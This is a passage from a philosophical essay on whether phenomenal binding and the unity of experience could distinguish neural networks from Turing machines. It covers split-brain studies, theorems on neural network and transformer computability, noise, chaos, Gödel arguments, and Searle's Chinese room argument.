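Others doubt that experience is always unified. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) lists unity among ten features that may or may not be essential to consciousness, and he distrusts introspection as a way to find out. Even careful introspectors disagree about basic matters. Some report constantly experiencing many things at once, including the feeling of their feet in their shoes and the hum of distant traffic. Others hold that we experience only the one or few things we attend to, in which case there is much less to bind.

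Introspection may also produce the unity that people find through it. To check whether the tone and the square are unified, the woman has to think about them together, and this may be what joins them. Schwitzgebel adds that people might quickly forget any disunified experiences they had. And even if every human experience were unified, that would tell us little about lizards, garden snails or AI systems, whose experiences might be less unified than ours. So if Pearce is right that computers cannot bind, they lack experiences like ours, but they could still have disunified ones, like the billions in his own micro-experiential zombie.

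Percy and Gómez-Emilsson reply that the binding problem doesn't require complete unity. If you have ever experienced two written words at the same time, something must have joined them. Even if consciousness is fragmented most of the time, or unified only when we attend to it, the unified cases still need an explanation. This seems right. Schwitzgebel's doubts show that step 1 may hold less often than Pearce assumes, but Pearce's argument requires only one case in which it holds.

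Avoiding the problem entirely requires denying that anyone ever experiences two things together. QRI acknowledges that people who regard consciousness as an ordinary computational process can do this. They can say that the brain only judges its contents to be together. *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) describes how a machine might come to make such judgements. The machine's signals need not form a single group at any moment. But when it reflects on its past experience, it can only recall groups of signals with predictive power, the same kind it uses to define external objects, so it will inevitably perceive that experience as a unified whole. To understand this whole as a unified *experience*, it must also be aware of the components. The preprint presents this as an account of unity, but it would equally well explain how a machine could be mistaken about its past, as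 Schwitzgebel suspects people may be.

### Does a unified mind need a unified physical state?

A common objection to step 3 is that it confuses what a representation is about with what it is made of. The words "red square" don't have to be red or square. A map of one island can cover four separate sheets, and a diary entry written on Tuesday can record that two events happened at the same moment on Monday. Similarly, scattered brain activity could represent a scene as unified, and processes that occur at different times could represent two events as simultaneous.

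This works well against anyone who infers a unified brain state from the fact that the world *looks* unified. But step 1 is about experiences that occur together, which is different from representing things as being together. Suppose that each sheet of the map had an experience of its own part of the island. Writing "this is all one island" on every sheet would not produce an experience of the whole. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected more generally that a statement of unity is "just more content", which separate subjects could each have. James made a related point about time when he wrote that a succession of feelings is not a feeling of succession.

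Step 3 has a different weakness, which is that one thing can have many parts. The step relies on the principle that identical things share all their properties, so if the mind is one thing, the physical state must be too. But a football team is one thing made up of eleven players, and many classical collections are one thing in the same way. Step 3 is true in this sense, but it doesn't rule those collections out, so Pearce needs a stricter kind of unity to reach step 4.

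Pearce's reason for demanding this unity is presumably close to James's. A team is one thing because people count it as one, but an experience is one for the person who has it, however others count it. QRI explicitly requires that the boundary of a mind be a fact that doesn't depend on who examines it. This is reasonable, but some things with parts also meet the requirement, since whether a wire connects two lamps doesn't depend on the observer either. To exclude connected classical parts, Pearce has to add that an experience cannot have a physical basis with separable parts, which is nearly the conclusion he wants to prove.

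One can also reject step 2. A functionalist need not identify the mind with a particular physical state. She can compare it to a computer file, which counts as one file even if the disk stores it in scattered blocks, because any program that opens it gets the whole file. Pearce would probably answer that the file is a single thing only for its users. He concedes that if abstract objects had the power to create experience, digital programs might be conscious, but he thinks physicalism rules this out.

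Chalmers has explored a form of dualism in which laws of nature link physical processes to experience. Such a law could assign one total experience to any network with a certain organisation. Pearce objects that giving up physicalism would make the success of modern technology a miracle. This objection seems too strong, because a law that added experience without changing physics would leave engineers' predictions unchanged, although experience might then have no effects of its own.

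### Distance and time

QRI also finds unity puzzling because no signal travels instantaneously. If you push one end of a pen, the other end moves slightly later, because the push travels through it at about the speed of sound. The brain encodes the square and the tone in different places, so nothing can pass between those places at the very moment the woman experiences both.

An unsigned entry in FQxI's 2025 essay contest *How Quantum is Life?* develops this into a dilemma for classical physics and applies it to neural networks. If the physical basis of an experience is spread over time, as a chain of neurons that fire one after another, the earlier links are gone when the later ones fire, because in classical physics the future depends only on the present state. If the basis is instead spread over space at a single moment, its parts cannot affect one another at that moment, because every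 influence takes time to arrive.

The argument assumes that the parts of an experience must interact at the instant it occurs. Many facts about a whole require no such interaction. Four posts can form a square at noon even though nothing passes between them at noon. The finite speed of signals therefore rules out instantaneous contact between parts of the brain, but not a momentary state with many parts. James had already asked why such a state should be an experience, and the speed of signals does not make his question any harder.

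Experience is also slow compared with signals in the brain. A nerve impulse travelling at 10 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in 10 milliseconds, whereas Pearce himself says our thoughts change over scores or hundreds of milliseconds. QRI accepts that the puzzle about signals goes away if a moment of consciousness corresponds to a short span of physical time. A theory would then have to define when the span begins and ends.

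Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, distinguishes the "Chord" view, on which the ingredients of a unified experience must all be present at the same time, like the notes of a chord, from the "Arpeggio" view, on which they only have to occur within the same window of time. If Chord is true, software on a strictly sequential machine cannot be conscious of anything that needs two or more simultaneous contributors. Bennett cites evidence that consciousness depends on synchrony and effective connectivity in the brain, and that people lose consciousness when these break down. This evidence fits Chord, but it would also fit the view that communication matters and exact timing does not.

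Chord would give some networks an advantage over a Turing machine. A Turing machine changes one tape cell at a time, while a network built from physical units can have its "red" and "square" units active at once. This advantage would come from the hardware, because the equations for units and weights are the same when a single processor works through them one at a time. Even then, simultaneous activity would not be enough by itself to produce one experience. In William James's example, twelve men each think of one word of a sentence at the same time, and James argues that there is still no consciousness of the whole sentence.

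### If communication unifies neurons, why not people?

QRI's page also gives a reason to doubt the common view that the brain's neurons share one mind because they exchange information. Members of a family exchange information too, but no family mind seems to result. Pearce makes the same comparison with the citizens of a country. Some brain areas also communicate more intensively among themselves than with the rest of the brain, so why does each not have its own mind?

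QRI imagines a brain with separate conscious entities for hearing, seeing and thinking. The thinking entity receives what it needs from the seeing entity, but only as a subtle intuition that visual information is present, without a vivid image. This arrangement seems as compatible with what we know about the brain as a unified mind is, so we can't predict that our minds are unified just from the fact that neurons communicate.

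One objection is that neurons communicate far more than people do. Speech carries only some tens of bits per second, far less than a single retina sends to the brain. QRI answers that the amount of communication cannot explain unity, because communication comes in degrees, while two experiences either occur together or do not.

Let *x* be the amount of communication between two halves of a system, from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum. Let *B*(*x*) be 1 if the halves share one experience and 0 if they do not, and suppose that *B*(0) = 0 and *B*(1) = 1. Since *B* never takes a value between 0 and 1, the intermediate value theorem implies that it is not continuous. At some level of communication, an arbitrarily small increase would therefore turn two subjects into one. Anyone who believes that small physical changes bring only small changes in experience has to reject this conclusion.

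One option is to accept the jump, as integrated information theory does. Such sudden changes are fairly common. In Minsky and Papert's figure of three parallel lines, moving one short stroke can connect or disconnect the whole figure. But a theory with a jump must still explain why subjects would merge at that amount of communication rather than at a slightly larger one.

Functionalists can also deny that unity is all-or-nothing by holding that unity *is* the integration of information. On this account, the redness and the tone belong to one experience to the extent that the same processes of memory, report and decision can use them together. A family lacks a mind of its own because no member can directly use what another sees, and because no single process controls what they all do. *B* could then be 0.5 if half of the information were available for joint use.

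Percy and Gómez-Emilsson give two reasons why information processing in general cannot be what unifies experience. First, scientists can correctly describe the brain as processing information at the level of molecules, neurons or whole regions, and functional binding occurs at all these levels, yet a person has experience at only one. Second, the brain processes a great deal of information unconsciously, and this processing is causally connected to conscious processing. Vinding adds that if causal connection were enough to form a single mind, the same computations would belong to a huge number of overlapping minds.

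Functionalists can still respond to these objections by saying that only a specific type of processing counts, and Percy and Gómez-Emilsson accept that functionalists may be able to specify one. In *Abandoning functionalism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic writes that they have yet to see a satisfactory functionalist account of binding. One commenter replied that they would sooner reinterpret functionalism to fit such objections than give it up. A functionalist who reinterprets the view this way should say in advance which processing unifies experience, because otherwise no fact about unity could count against the view.

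### Patients with divided brains

If unity depends on communication, cutting communication within a brain should reduce that unity. Surgeons have done this to treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibres that connects the two hemispheres. From the 1960s onwards, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others tested these "split-brain" patients by flashing pictures to one side of the point they were looking at. A picture on the left reaches only the right hemisphere, while the left hemisphere usually controls speech. A patient shown a picture of a spoon on the left may say he saw nothing. Yet his left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls, can pick out a spoon by touch from among hidden objects.

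Sperry concluded that each hemisphere had its own stream of consciousness. But most patients behave like one person outside the laboratory, and philosophers have proposed several alternatives. Bayne later suggested that consciousness switches rapidly between the hemispheres and is unified at every moment. Michael Lockwood took seriously the possibility that unity can be partial. A patient's two hemispheres might share a mood through deeper brain structures that the surgeon left intact, while the sight on the left and the sight on the right are each experienced together with the mood but not with each other. If this is even possible, binding is not as simple as the all-or-nothing argument requires.

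Bayne and Chalmers had already pointed out that the patients' behaviour shows a failure of *access*, which may not be a failure of phenomenal unity. They drew on an experiment in which George Sperling briefly showed people a grid of letters. Participants could not report the whole grid, but they could report most of any single row if a high, medium or low tone, played just after the letters vanished, indicated which one. Perhaps they experienced all the letters together and could only use a few at a time. Likewise, a split-brain patient might experience both sides of the scene together while no single process in his brain could use both. This position is consistent, but if unity can survive without showing up in anything the patient does, we cannot learn much from behaviour about where it is absent.

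In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported results from two patients that complicate the classic picture. The patients could indicate, with either hand or in words, whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their visual field, but they could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues described this as divided perception with undivided consciousness. Critics answered that simple information might pass between the hemispheres through the remaining pathways or through cues from small movements.

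In 2025 Tyler Santander and colleagues reported that cutting the whole corpus callosum greatly reduced the coordination of activity between the brain's hemispheres. But where about a centimetre of fibres remained at the back, the hemispheres still worked together much as they do in an undivided brain. If phenomenal unity follows this kind of integration, it does not shrink in proportion to the number of fibres cut. The study measured brain activity and behaviour, so it does not establish whether unity follows integration.

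Split-brain patients are evidence that communication between the parts of a brain affects what a person can bring together. Pearce can accept this, since he could say that the fibres are needed to set up whatever physical state he thinks is unified. But the patients also weaken the comparison with families. If cutting fibres can divide a mind, or at least come close, ordinary people may remain separate because no such fibres connect them. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their brains. Their family and doctors say that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. These reports are largely informal, and even if they are accurate, the twins could be two subjects who receive some of the same signals.

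## Can a neural network compute what a Turing machine cannot?

Reading (a) of the suggestion is that neural networks compute functions that no Turing machine can. This claim concerns only inputs and outputs, and mathematicians have been proving theorems about it since the 1940s. Whether it is true depends mainly on how much information a single unit can hold.

### Units that are on or off

McCulloch and Pitts obtained the earliest results in *A Logical Calculus of Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They studied networks of idealised neurons, threshold units that either fire or stay silent. Three such neurons can be in 2³ = 8 states, and *N* of them can be in 2ᴺ. A device with a fixed number of states and no other memory is a finite automaton, so these networks are finite automata. In the early 1950s, Kleene's *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* showed which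 input patterns such devices can detect, and Kleene called them regular.

Some simple patterns are not regular. Suppose a network receives a row of shapes one at a time, first the reds and then the blues, and must decide whether there are as many reds as blues. With three neurons it has eight states, but there are nine possible counts from 0 to 8 reds. At least two of these counts, perhaps 2 and 7, must leave the network in the same state. If two blues follow, it will give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them. With more neurons, the same error occurs in longer rows. A Turing machine can do the task for a row of any length by crossing off one red on its tape for each blue.

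McCulloch and Pitts remarked that their networks could compute everything a Turing machine can if given a tape and the means to read and write on it. Without a tape, networks with feedback loops can compute some of the same numbers, "but no others, and not all of them". Laptops are useful despite a similar limit. Their memory is also finite, so a laptop is, strictly speaking, a finite automaton with an enormous number of states.

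### Fractions as memory

To match a Turing machine, a network of fixed size needs memory that can grow without limit. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, stored this memory in the network's activations. Their units add up weighted inputs as before, but can output any number from 0 to 1. A unit outputs 0 if its sum is below 0, 1 if the sum is above 1, and otherwise the sum itself. Since a fraction can have any number of digits, one unit can store a string of symbols of any length.

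The string is written in base 4, with the digit 3 for a 1 and the digit 1 for a 0. The string 1, 0, 1 becomes

*q* = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

To read the first symbol, the network computes 4*q* − 2. This gives 1.4375, which the unit cuts down to 1, so the first symbol is a 1. To remove that symbol, the network computes 4*q* − 3, which gives 7/16, the code for the remaining string 0, 1. (If the first symbol had been a 0, the network would have computed 4*q* − 1.) Reading the new first symbol gives 4 × 7/16 − 2 = −0.25, which the unit raises to 0. To put a symbol on the front, the network divides by 4 and adds 3/4 for a 1 or 1/4 for a 0. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates gaps between the codes, so the network never has to distinguish two numbers that are very close together.

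Two such numbers can replace a Turing machine's tape. One stores the symbols to the left of the head and the other stores those to the right, so moving the head moves a symbol from one number to the other. Siegelmann and Sontag used this encoding to prove that networks with rational weights (ratios of whole numbers) can compute every function that a Turing machine can. A network of 1,058 units can simulate a universal Turing machine. Networks with rational weights cannot compute anything more, because a Turing machine can simulate them by doing arithmetic with fractions.

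### Weights with infinitely many digits

Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not fractions, and no program can produce their digits. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) proved in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* that networks whose weights can be any real numbers can compute things that Turing machines cannot, and that a single irrational weight is enough.

The simplest example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program eventually stops or runs forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no Turing machine can do this correctly for every program. If we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can define *w* as the number between 0 and 1 whose *k*th digit after the point in base 4 is 3 if program *k* halts and 1 if it does not. If programs 1 and 3 halt and program 2 runs forever, *w* begins 0.313. A unit with a constant activation of 1 can pass *w* to another unit through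 a connection whose weight is *w*. The network then determines whether program *k* halts by removing the first *k* − 1 digits and reading the next one, using the arithmetic above. Nobody could calculate *w*, but it is a definite number, and a network with this weight solves the halting problem. Siegelmann also gives the halting problem as an example of what the model can do, on a page called *Super-Turing Computation*.

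The same trick works for any list of yes-or-no answers, but it is slow. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so the answer for a string of 30 bits may be more than a billion digits into the weight. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a network needs exponential time to answer almost every set of such questions.

If the running time may grow only polynomially with the input length *n*, for example as *n*² or *n*³, these networks solve exactly the problems in a class called P/poly. A problem belongs to P/poly if a Turing machine can solve it in polynomial time with an "advice" string. The advice must be the same for all inputs of a given length, and its own length may grow only polynomially, but it need not be computable. For example, if the question of whether program *k* halts is written as a row of *k* ones, there is only one question of each length. A single bit of advice answers it, so this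 version of the halting problem is in P/poly. Balcazar (1997) notes that P/poly also excludes some functions that a Turing machine can compute. These take too long to compute even with advice.

The proof also shows that the extra power comes from the digits of the network's real weights. In a computation of *T* steps, only a number of those digits proportional to *T* can affect the output, so a Turing machine that received them as advice could compute the same result. Balcazar attributes the difference to the unlimited amount of information a real weight can contain, whereas a Turing machine or a rational network has a finite description.

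### What noise does

Suppose that the weight for the halting problem is wrong by one part in a million. Each time the network removes a digit, it multiplies what is left by 4, which also multiplies the error by 4. At the tenth digit, the error is 4⁹ millionths, or about 0.26, and the reading may be wrong. At the eleventh, the error is about 1.05, which is larger than the whole range from 0 to 1. The network can therefore read about ten answers, which a Turing machine could store on its tape. Twenty answers would require precision of one part in a trillion. The best atomic clocks are accurate to about one part in 10¹⁸, which would be enough for thirty answers. A hundred answers would require about one part in 10⁶⁰.

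For any fixed running time, a small enough error is harmless, which is why Siegelmann and Sontag call their networks mildly robust. But the error the network can tolerate shrinks by a constant factor with every further step. The calculation also understates the problem, because it assumes one error at the start and perfect arithmetic afterwards. In a physical network, noise would disturb every unit at every step.

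In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen proved that a network with noise of this kind can detect only regular patterns, which makes it no more powerful than the finite automata of 1943. They assume that the network's state stays within a bounded region and that random noise shifts it after each step, with probabilities that satisfy a mild continuity condition. The network must give the right answer with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. The result holds however weak the noise is, even if the network's weights can be any real numbers and there is no limit on its running time. Roughly, noise blurs states that lie close together, and a bounded region has room for only a finite number of states that remain distinguishable. Maass and Orponen also show that a network can detect any given regular pattern with perfect reliability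 if the noise never exceeds a certain size.

Gaussian noise is usually small, but like many kinds of noise, it has no maximum size. Maass and Sontag proved in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a network with feedback and noise of this type cannot reliably determine even whether its input began with a 0, because its answer to a long input can depend only on the last few symbols.

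Large disturbances erase a network's memory of its earlier input. Suppose that at every step, whatever the network's present state, there is at least a 1% chance that its next state comes from one fixed distribution that does not depend on what went before. After *r* steps, the first symbol can change the probability of a "yes" by at most 0.99ʳ. To tell whether an input begins with 0 and be right at least 90% of the time, the network must say "yes" with a probability of at least 0.9 for inputs that begin with 0 and at most 0.1 for the others, a difference of at least 0.8. But 0.99²³ is about 0.79, so after 23 steps the network can no longer meet this standard.

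The theorem covers almost any device whose state consists of continuous quantities within a limited range, including a laptop with its voltages. The laptop's designers have made the chance of an erasing disturbance so small that it hardly ever matters. Noise therefore deprives a network of its infinitely many digits, but it does not make networks inferior to ordinary computers.

Siegelmann and Sontag themselves conceded that their work might be irrelevant to human cognition, because researchers often regard neurons as low-precision devices. But they also suggested that precision might be limited only for observers, or more generally in interactions with the environment, while the network's inner state remained infinitely precise. The noise theorems do not rule this out, because they do not apply to a network whose inner state is undisturbed. The suggestion is implausible for a brain, however,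 because ions move at random in every cell.

### Who supplied the answers?

The logician Martin Davis objected to the claim of extra power even for a noise-free network. He was responding to Siegelmann's book, subtitled "Beyond the Turing Limit", in *Precision and Turing-computability* (Davis 2002), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. He pointed out that the weights are in effect inputs, although Siegelmann doesn't call them that. He considered it no great feat that "by allowing arbitrary inputs, she gets arbitrary outputs".

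In the example above, whoever chose *w* already had to know which programs halt, so the network did not compute this itself. A Turing machine that started with the same infinite list on its tape would also solve the halting problem. The comparison between networks and Turing machines was unfair because only the networks had the list.

Davis was replying to José Félix Costa, who had defended Siegelmann by arguing that the interesting result is the exact match between what such networks compute in polynomial time and the class P/poly. Costa did not claim that anyone could build such a network. This seems right as a defence of the mathematics. But someone who hopes that brains compute more than Turing machines can needs to explain how a brain gets its special weight. Learning would not provide it, at least in the usual models, because a learning rule that starts with rational weights and changes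 them by rational amounts a finite number of times ends with rational weights.

Perhaps nature provides uncomputable numbers. *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* (2006) points out that many physical theories assume continuous quantities, and that most real numbers in any interval are uncomputable. If these theories are literally true, the strength of a synapse may well be an uncomputable number. But the digits of a number picked at random would almost certainly resemble a record of coin tosses. To solve the halting problem, the brain would need one of the special numbers whose digits encode the answers.

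No one could confirm from a machine's outputs that it had computed something a Turing machine cannot. Davis (2006), in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, imagines engineers who unveil a machine and guarantee that it will print an uncomputable sequence of numbers. Onlookers will only ever see a finite part of the sequence, and every finite sequence is the beginning of infinitely many computable ones. The same problem arises if people appear to do something uncomputable, because everything people have ever said and done is finite.

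### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, run on digital computers at limited precision. A Turing machine can therefore compute anything they compute, and recent theorems concern how much less transformers can compute than a Turing machine.

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied transformers that have a fixed number of layers and answer in a single pass. They proved that if the number of bits used for each value grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many threshold gates, which are close relatives of McCulloch and Pitts's neurons. If the number of bits per value stays fixed however long the input is, the transformer can solve fewer problems. According to a 2024 result by Zhiyuan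 Li and colleagues, it then cannot even determine in a single pass whether an arbitrarily long row of bits contains an even number of 1s.

In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal described these limits more exactly. In one paper they gave a transformer blank extra tokens to use as working space and showed that, with an idealised form of attention, it can solve all the problems in TC⁰ and no others. In another they studied graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a chain of links joins two given points. This resembles Minsky and Papert's test for connected figures. Most complexity theorists believe that the problem lies outside TC⁰, and if so, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve it. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can solve it if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which means that doubling the input requires only a fixed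 number of extra layers.

Language models can also write down intermediate steps and read them back, which gives them something like a tape. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that a transformer with a polynomial number of such steps can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps or the amount of text it can read back, a transformer could imitate any Turing machine. McCulloch and Pitts had said much the same about their own networks with a tape.

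Li and colleagues obtained the larger class P/poly for transformers that write intermediate steps, even at a fixed precision, but they allowed a different transformer for each input length. The extra information is in the weights, as it was for Siegelmann and Sontag, but here it is spread over infinitely many networks instead of infinitely many digits.

### Chaos

In *Cognition, Chaos and Non-Deterministic Symbolic Computation*, Kentridge looks to chaos for a difference between neural networks and symbol manipulation. The paper compares networks with the Chinese room, Searle's thought experiment about a man who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules. The rules are deterministic, meaning the same symbols always lead to the same next symbol. Kentridge argues that no symbolic description of a network capable of cognition could be deterministic in this way.

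Kentridge says such a network needs non-linear units to learn arbitrary classifications and feedback to process information over time. A network with both can be chaotic, so that tiny differences between starting states grow into large differences in behavior. To describe the network in symbols, one divides its possible states into regions, assigns a symbol to each region, and records at regular intervals which region the network is in. Each region contains many slightly different states with different futures, so the present symbol doesn't determine the next one, and the rules can give only probabilities. Smaller regions give better predictions. On Kentridge's account, a Chinese speaker has access to a hierarchy of these descriptions, from coarse to fine, while the man in the Chinese room has only a single level of symbols and deterministic rules.

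Removing digits from a stored number is a chaotic process, so we can use it to test this argument. Label the state "high" if its first digit is 3 and "low" if it is 1. Two numbers that share their first ten digits will produce the same ten labels, after which the labels may differ. An observer who records only the labels has to treat the eleventh as random. But the process is deterministic, since each state is the previous one multiplied by 4, minus its first digit. A Turing machine given the starting fraction will get every label right. The unpredictability comes from discarding information about the state, and a system can be unpredictable in this way without computing anything a Turing machine cannot. Kentridge grants that the underlying behaviour is, "in theory, deterministic".

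If the starting number were uncomputable, a Turing machine could not produce all the labels. But the number would then play the same role as the special weight, so noise and Davis's objection apply to it too. Genuine randomness would not help either. Suppose a machine tosses a coin 20 times during a calculation and reaches the right answer with more than half of the possible sequences of tosses. An ordinary Turing machine can run the calculation with all 2²⁰ sequences, about a million, and take the majority answer.

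Kentridge also argues that cognition *has* to be chaotic. He cites James Crutchfield and Karl Young, who found that finite automata can describe non-linear systems before the onset of chaos, but that describing the transition to chaos requires more powerful automata. He adds that finite automata cannot capture the grammars of natural languages. His argument has some merit, because Siegelmann and Sontag's method of storing strings also depends on magnifying small differences, as chaotic systems do. But people lose track of a sentence after a few levels of nested clauses, so a large finite automaton might match what they actually say and understand.

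Harnad replies in *Harnad responds* by asking whether simulated chaos would be enough. If not, real chaos must be essential to cognition as real heat is to a furnace, and he sees no clear argument for this in Kentridge's paper. If so, a program with numerical probabilities and pseudo-random numbers could perform the same way, and he says "we would of course be back where we were in the beginning". These seem to me to be the only options for reading (a).

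 Chaos that had to be physical would make the network a different kind of thing, but it would still compute the same functions.

### Quantum computers

A quantum computer can compute only the functions that a Turing machine can, as David Deutsch recognised in 1985 when he described a universal quantum computer. The state of *n* qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, is a list of 2ⁿ numbers called amplitudes, and each operation changes the list by multiplication and addition. A Turing machine can store the list, carry out the operations to any precision required, and calculate the probability of each output. The only exception would be an operation with an uncomputable number built into it, like the special weight.

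But the imitation may be extremely slow. Fifty qubits have about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, and each additional qubit doubles the number. In 1994 Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers in polynomial time. No known method for ordinary computers can do this, although nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. Quantum computers are a good example of reading (b), but connectionist networks have no qubits and so do not share this advantage. Whether quantum states could unify an experience is a separate question.

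### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, from 1989 onwards, made the best-known argument that human thought is uncomputable. Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true sentence, *G*, that the rules cannot prove. In effect, *G* states that these rules do not prove *G*. If a mathematician's reasoning followed such a system, she could not prove *G*. But she can apparently see that *G* is true, so her reasoning must go beyond the rules. The same argument would apply to any other set of rules, and therefore to any Turing machine.

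The usual objection is that she can see that *G* is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent. She has shown only that *G* is true if the rules are consistent, which the formal system can also prove. Rules complicated enough to describe all of a mathematician's reasoning would be very hard to check for consistency, and mathematicians do make mistakes.

Chalmers describes Penrose as apparently a functionalist who rejects computationalism, since Penrose holds that no algorithm can capture some of the mind's causal properties. Siegelmann and Sontag offered their real-weight networks as a possible answer to Penrose's challenge, because these networks can compute things a Turing machine cannot, even when their computing time is limited. But even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would not support the claim that phenomenal binding adds computing power. Its premises concern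 what a mathematician can know to be true, and they would be just as plausible if her experiences were disunified.

### More functions, or the same ones sooner?

Reading (a) is true of an idealised network with no noise and a weight set to exactly the right value with infinite precision, but not of any network that engineers run on digital computers. There is no good evidence that it is true of brains.

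Reading (b) is more plausible. If 1,000 units all connect to one another, a physical network can do a million multiplications at once, while a single processor has to do them in turn. But Turing machines and networks with rational weights can simulate each other with at most a polynomial slowdown, so switching to a network will not bring a problem that takes a Turing machine exponential time down to polynomial time. Siegelmann and Sontag think it unlikely that even networks with real weights could solve the hardest problems in the class NP, which includes many scheduling and routing problems, in polynomial time. Parallel hardware can also speed up symbolic programs. For functional binding, a Turing machine can have the advantage over a network, as the six-rule machine does.

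These theorems classify machines by memory, precision, noise and running time, and none of them derives extra power from the unity of experience. In Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, the part of the network that retrieves information from the special weight has only 16 units, each of which adds up a few numbers. Pearce would deny that those units bind anything, but their output would be the same even if he were wrong. Someone arguing from phenomenal binding to reading (a) or (b) would have to show that a unified experience gives a system precision or speed that its separate parts could not have.

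## Does the Chinese room argument apply to neural networks?

On reading (c) of the suggestion, a network could have an experience that running a program does not guarantee. The best-known argument that programs do not guarantee a mind is the Chinese room, which John Searle published in 1980. He was responding to claims that a program from Yale literally understood the stories it answered questions about. That program manipulated symbols in the narrow sense, so critics could ask whether the argument also applied to networks. Searle replied that it did, and that a network's parallel activity makes no difference. If he is right about that, parallel activity alone cannot explain phenomenal binding.

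### The room

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle imagines sitting in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese, and the rules identify the characters only by their shapes. People outside hand him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to hand back answers, without knowing that they are questions and answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese and has no way to learn it. Searle concludes that a computer doesn't understand Chinese just by running the same program, because it also has only symbols and rules.

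He also states the argument in three axioms and a conclusion:

1. Programs are formal, or "syntactic". Their rules apply to symbols by shape, without regard to meaning.
2. Minds have contents, or "semantics". A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
4. Therefore running a program neither amounts to having a mind nor guarantees one.

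Searle calls his target "strong AI", the view that anything running the right program must have a mind, whatever it is made of. He accepts that machines can think, since he considers brains to be machines, and he leaves open whether people could build a thinking machine from other materials. He argues that such a machine would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, and that a program alone cannot supply them.

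The argument rests mostly on Axiom 3, which Searle regards as a logical truth. He supports it by pointing out that the same symbols can have many interpretations. In the room, he could decide that the characters stood for chess moves, and someone looking through the window could read them as stock market predictions. Similarly, nothing in the rules of the six-rule Turing machine makes one interpretation of its symbols correct. Its tape R S B C meant "red square, blue circle", and the machine named the colour of the square. But R and B could equally stand for Rita and Boris, and S and C for "sings" and "cooks". The same six rules would then answer the question "Who sings?"

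Six rules are easy to reinterpret, but a program that can converse for hours is harder, because the new interpretation has to make sense of every answer the program would give to every possible question. Searle says the number of interpretations is unlimited, which is doubtful if they have to be sensible. But he needs only two that fit equally well to show that the rules alone do not determine what the symbols mean.

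### A dark room with a magnet in it

Paul and Patricia Churchland answered Searle in the same issue of *Scientific American*. They agree that the room does not understand Chinese, but deny that Searle can know axiom 3 to be true. Classical AI was based on the hypothesis that symbols would produce a mind if a program arranged their interactions in the right way. Axiom 3 is simply the denial of that hypothesis, so Searle assumes what he set out to prove.

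They illustrate this with a parallel argument about light. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. They imagine a critic replying that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone are not enough for luminance. To prove the last point, the critic asks a man in a dark room to wave a magnet up and down. The man produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black.

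The critic would have been wrong. A magnet that moves up and down once a second produces waves about 300,000 kilometres long, while visible light has wavelengths of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The room contains the same kind of radiation as a sunlit room, but its intensity and frequency are far too low for human eyes to detect. According to Churchland and Churchland, the fact that the Chinese room seems to contain no understanding is equally poor evidence about what syntax can do, especially when we know so little about how brains produce meaning.

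In "Could a Machine Think?", Paul and Patricia Churchland defend classical AI against the Chinese room argument, but they expect classical AI to fail for practical reasons, such as its slowness at recognising objects. They put their hopes in parallel networks. They think Searle's argument would not threaten these networks even if it were sound, because he aimed it at machines that manipulate symbols.

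This conclusion does not follow, because axiom 1 requires symbol manipulation only in the broad sense. Networks do not manipulate symbols in the narrow sense, but they do in the broad one. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, regardless of what the numbers mean. Chalmers, who is also sympathetic to networks, calls exempting them in this way fallacious because nearly all connectionist models are programs.

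### One man or a gym full of men

Searle replied that the analogy with light fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas symbols as such have none. A 0 or a 1 can only bring about the next step in the program. Defenders of strong AI cannot appeal to the hardware's effects instead, because they hold that the hardware is irrelevant. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that abstract symbols produce minds. But functionalists tie the mind to the causal organisation that a program gives the machine running it, and that organisation is physical.

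Searle's main answer about networks is that one man can do all their computations by hand. The theorems in the previous section imply that a serial machine can compute whatever an ordinary parallel network can. For the unit that detects red squares, the man adds its two inputs on paper, sees that the total exceeds the threshold, writes a 1 in that unit's box, and moves on to the next unit. After billions of such steps, he hands out a Chinese sentence, but he understands no more Chinese than he did when he followed the rule book.

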